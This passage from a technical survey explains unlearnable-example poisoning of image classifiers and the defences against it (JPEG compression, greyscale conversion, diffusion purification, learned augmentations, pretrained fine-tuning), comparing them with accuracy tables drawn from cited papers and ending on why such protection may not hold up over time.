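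One version saves the training images as low-quality JPEG files. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones heavily. Many poisons consist mostly of these fine patterns. The other main version converts the images to greyscale, which removes noise that depends on differences between the colour channels. For instance, if the noise raises a pixel's red value by 8 and lowers its green value by 4, its grey value barely changes, because the standard conversion gives green about twice the weight of red.

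Diffusion purification uses a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The victim adds random noise to each training image, which masks much of the perturbation, and the network then reconstructs a natural-looking picture. This requires a suitable diffusion model trained on unpoisoned images.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues introduced orthogonal projection in their 2023 paper on unlearnable datasets. The victim trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, then removes from every image the directions this classifier uses. The method should work best when all images in a class share a simple linear pattern.

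*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these defences against many attacks, always with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the victim. The figures are clean test accuracies in per cent. The "augmentation" column refers to a method explained below, and the last row is the paper's own attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | JPEG | Greyscale | Augmentation | Diffusion | Projection |
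|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.3 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 31.4 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 21.0 | 66.5 | 86.3 | 46.4 |
| Synthetic noise | 22.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 67.8 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 89.7 |
| Autoregressive | 11.7 | 83.8 | 81.3 | 38.9 | 45.8 | 87.2 | 29.5 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 25.8 | 59.1 | 81.0 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 82.1 | 30.2 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 9.4 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 22.8 | 82.6 | 12.6 |
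| GUE | 11.7 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 89.5 | 31.3 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Random filters | 25.5 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 22.9 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 28.7 |
| Dual-branch | 13.3 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 57.5 | 12.8 |

JPEG compression is the most dependable of the defences that need little computation. It brought accuracy to between 78.9% and 81.6% for 11 of the 12 older attacks in the full comparison, including the robust noise that took almost a day to craft. The similar results across different attacks suggest that compression removes nearly all of the poison and that the remaining loss comes from the damage it does to the images. The exception is the random-filter attack, which blurs all the images of a class in the same way. Compression leaves this blur in place because it is a coarse change.

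Diffusion purification usually recovered a few more points of accuracy than JPEG, but it also failed on the random filters. A defence designed for that attack reached 72.0% by applying random distortions to the images.

The effect of greyscale depends much more on the attack. It was the best defence against error-minimizing noise and GUE, and recovered part of the lost accuracy for synthetic, autoregressive and robust error-minimizing noise. But it did nothing against self-ensemble protection and lowered accuracy further under adversarial poisoning. The features in adversarial noise evidently do not depend much on colour. Projection worked against synthetic noise and GUE but failed against autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can hardly separate by class.

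If the victim picks the best of the seven defences for each attack, accuracy is above 82% for 11 of the 12 older attacks. The victim needs some clean, labelled test images to make that choice. Without them, it may not notice that the first model it trained is poor.

Wang and colleagues have an incentive to show that older attacks are weak, and their table includes neither DeepConfuse nor gradient alignment. But their JPEG results agree with another team's, described below.

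### Searching for augmentations that hurt

The "augmentation" column shows the results of a defence that combines strong augmentation with the idea behind adversarial training. The victim makes several heavily altered copies of each image, for example with distorted colours or shuffled colour channels, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. If the loss jumps on a copy, the shortcut probably no longer works there. The poisoner's budget of a few brightness levels doesn't limit these changes, which are much larger.

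The results vary a lot between attacks and between runs. On GUE images, the standard deviation over three runs was 17 points, so a single run is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace the random choice with a search. They first train a surrogate on the poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut, and then freeze it. A second program learns which of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and changes of colour, raise the surrogate's loss the most. To make this search possible with gradients, the program applies all the operations at once and blends the results, and it learns the blending weights. Without further limits it could simply destroy the pictures, so the objective also penalises changes to the pixels and to the features that another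 pretrained network detects:

```
maximise:   surrogate's loss on altered images   −   λ₁ × change in features   −   λ₂ × change in pixels
```

When the victim trained normally on images altered with the learned operations, clean accuracy stayed near 25% because some random combinations of these operations left the shortcut intact. The victim therefore still has to make several altered copies of each image in the early epochs and train on the hardest one.

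With that schedule, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, compared with 77.29% with random operations. On neural tangent noise the figures were 85.88% and 80.28%, and for the smaller MobileNetV2 they were 83.28% and 66.45%. For DeepConfuse and autoregressive noise, however, random operations did better than learned ones. Dang and colleagues had learned the operations on error-minimizing noise, and they conclude that learned operations specialise in the kind of shortcut they were trained on. A victim facing an unknown attack could repeat the search on its own poisoned images, since the surrogate needs no clean data.

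### Starting from a pretrained network

Many victims may avoid much of the poison's effect without meaning to, by starting from a pretrained network. In the paper that introduced BAIT, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs. With error-minimizing noise added to the CIFAR-10 training images, it reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% when trained from random weights. Robust error-minimizing noise better resists adversarial training, but it gave less protection in this experiment. The pretrained network reached 74.46%, compared with 15.18% from random weights. The same fine-tuning on clean images gave 84.10%.

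A pretrained network already detects useful features, so it can reduce its loss by connecting them to the labels, relying less on a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested whether the pretraining was responsible by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell as they replaced more of them.

BAIT, which keeps this network at 14.40% accuracy, also survives moderate JPEG compression. At a quality of 20 out of 100, accuracy was still only 27.48%. At a quality of 10 it jumped to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed equally hard. Li and colleagues note that such compression visibly damages the images, but this matters little to a victim who only wants to train a classifier. GUE, the strongest of the earlier attacks on this network, was much more fragile, and very light compression at a quality of 90 raised accuracy from 23.17% to 60.94%.

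### Hiding part of the poison in the colours

Wang and colleagues' dual-branch attack is the only one in the table that kept accuracy below 60% under every defence. One branch adds adversarial noise within the usual 8/255 limit, using five checkpoints from a surrogate's training to target the class three places down the class list. The other branch shifts the colour of every image in a class by adding one constant to the red values, another to the green and a third to the blue. A gradient-free search chooses these constants so that they also push the surrogate's predictions towards the wrong class.

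A uniform colour shift survives JPEG compression because JPEG preserves the average of each block. The shift can also lie outside the range that adversarial training searches. It is limited by visual similarity scores rather than by a maximum change per pixel, so the total change can exceed 8/255, and Tao and colleagues' inequality need not hold at that radius. Comparing it with attacks that stay within 8/255 is therefore not quite fair.

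Wang and colleagues tested each branch separately and found that the colour shifts provided most of the resistance. With the adversarial noise alone, adversarial training restored accuracy to 77.5% and JPEG compression to 80.7%. With the colour shifts alone, the same defences reached only 29.0% and 31.9%, but greyscale reached 64.4%. When the branches are combined, each resists defences that work against the other.

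A victim who knows how the dual-branch attack works can counter its two components in turn. Wang and colleagues subtracted each image's own average from each colour channel and rescaled the result, which removes any constant shift, and then applied JPEG compression. The ResNet-18's accuracy recovered to 67.97%, compared with 28.9% with compression alone. These two simple steps undo most of the attack's effect, although it remains the strongest in these tests, since the same treatment raised accuracy to about 80% against the older attacks.

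### The victim can wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that an owner can't improve an image's protection after releasing it, because anyone who copied the image keeps that version. Training methods, meanwhile, continue to improve, so the poisoner has to defeat methods that don't exist yet, while the victim needs only one of them to work. This argument applies to every attack of this kind. Even Fu and colleagues, who develop such protection, acknowledge that an owner cannot modify the data after publishing them.

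Their own noise, for example, was the strongest known protection against adversarial training when it appeared in 2022. A scraper who saved the protected images that year could have compressed them with the JPEG defence when it was published in 2023 and, judging by the 2026 comparison, trained a model with about 81% accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how long the protection has to last. A company that wants a one-year lead over its competitors may be satisfied if they take a year to find a working defence. Someone who doesn't want a face-recognition system to identify them needs protection for much longer, because photographs of a face remain useful for many years.
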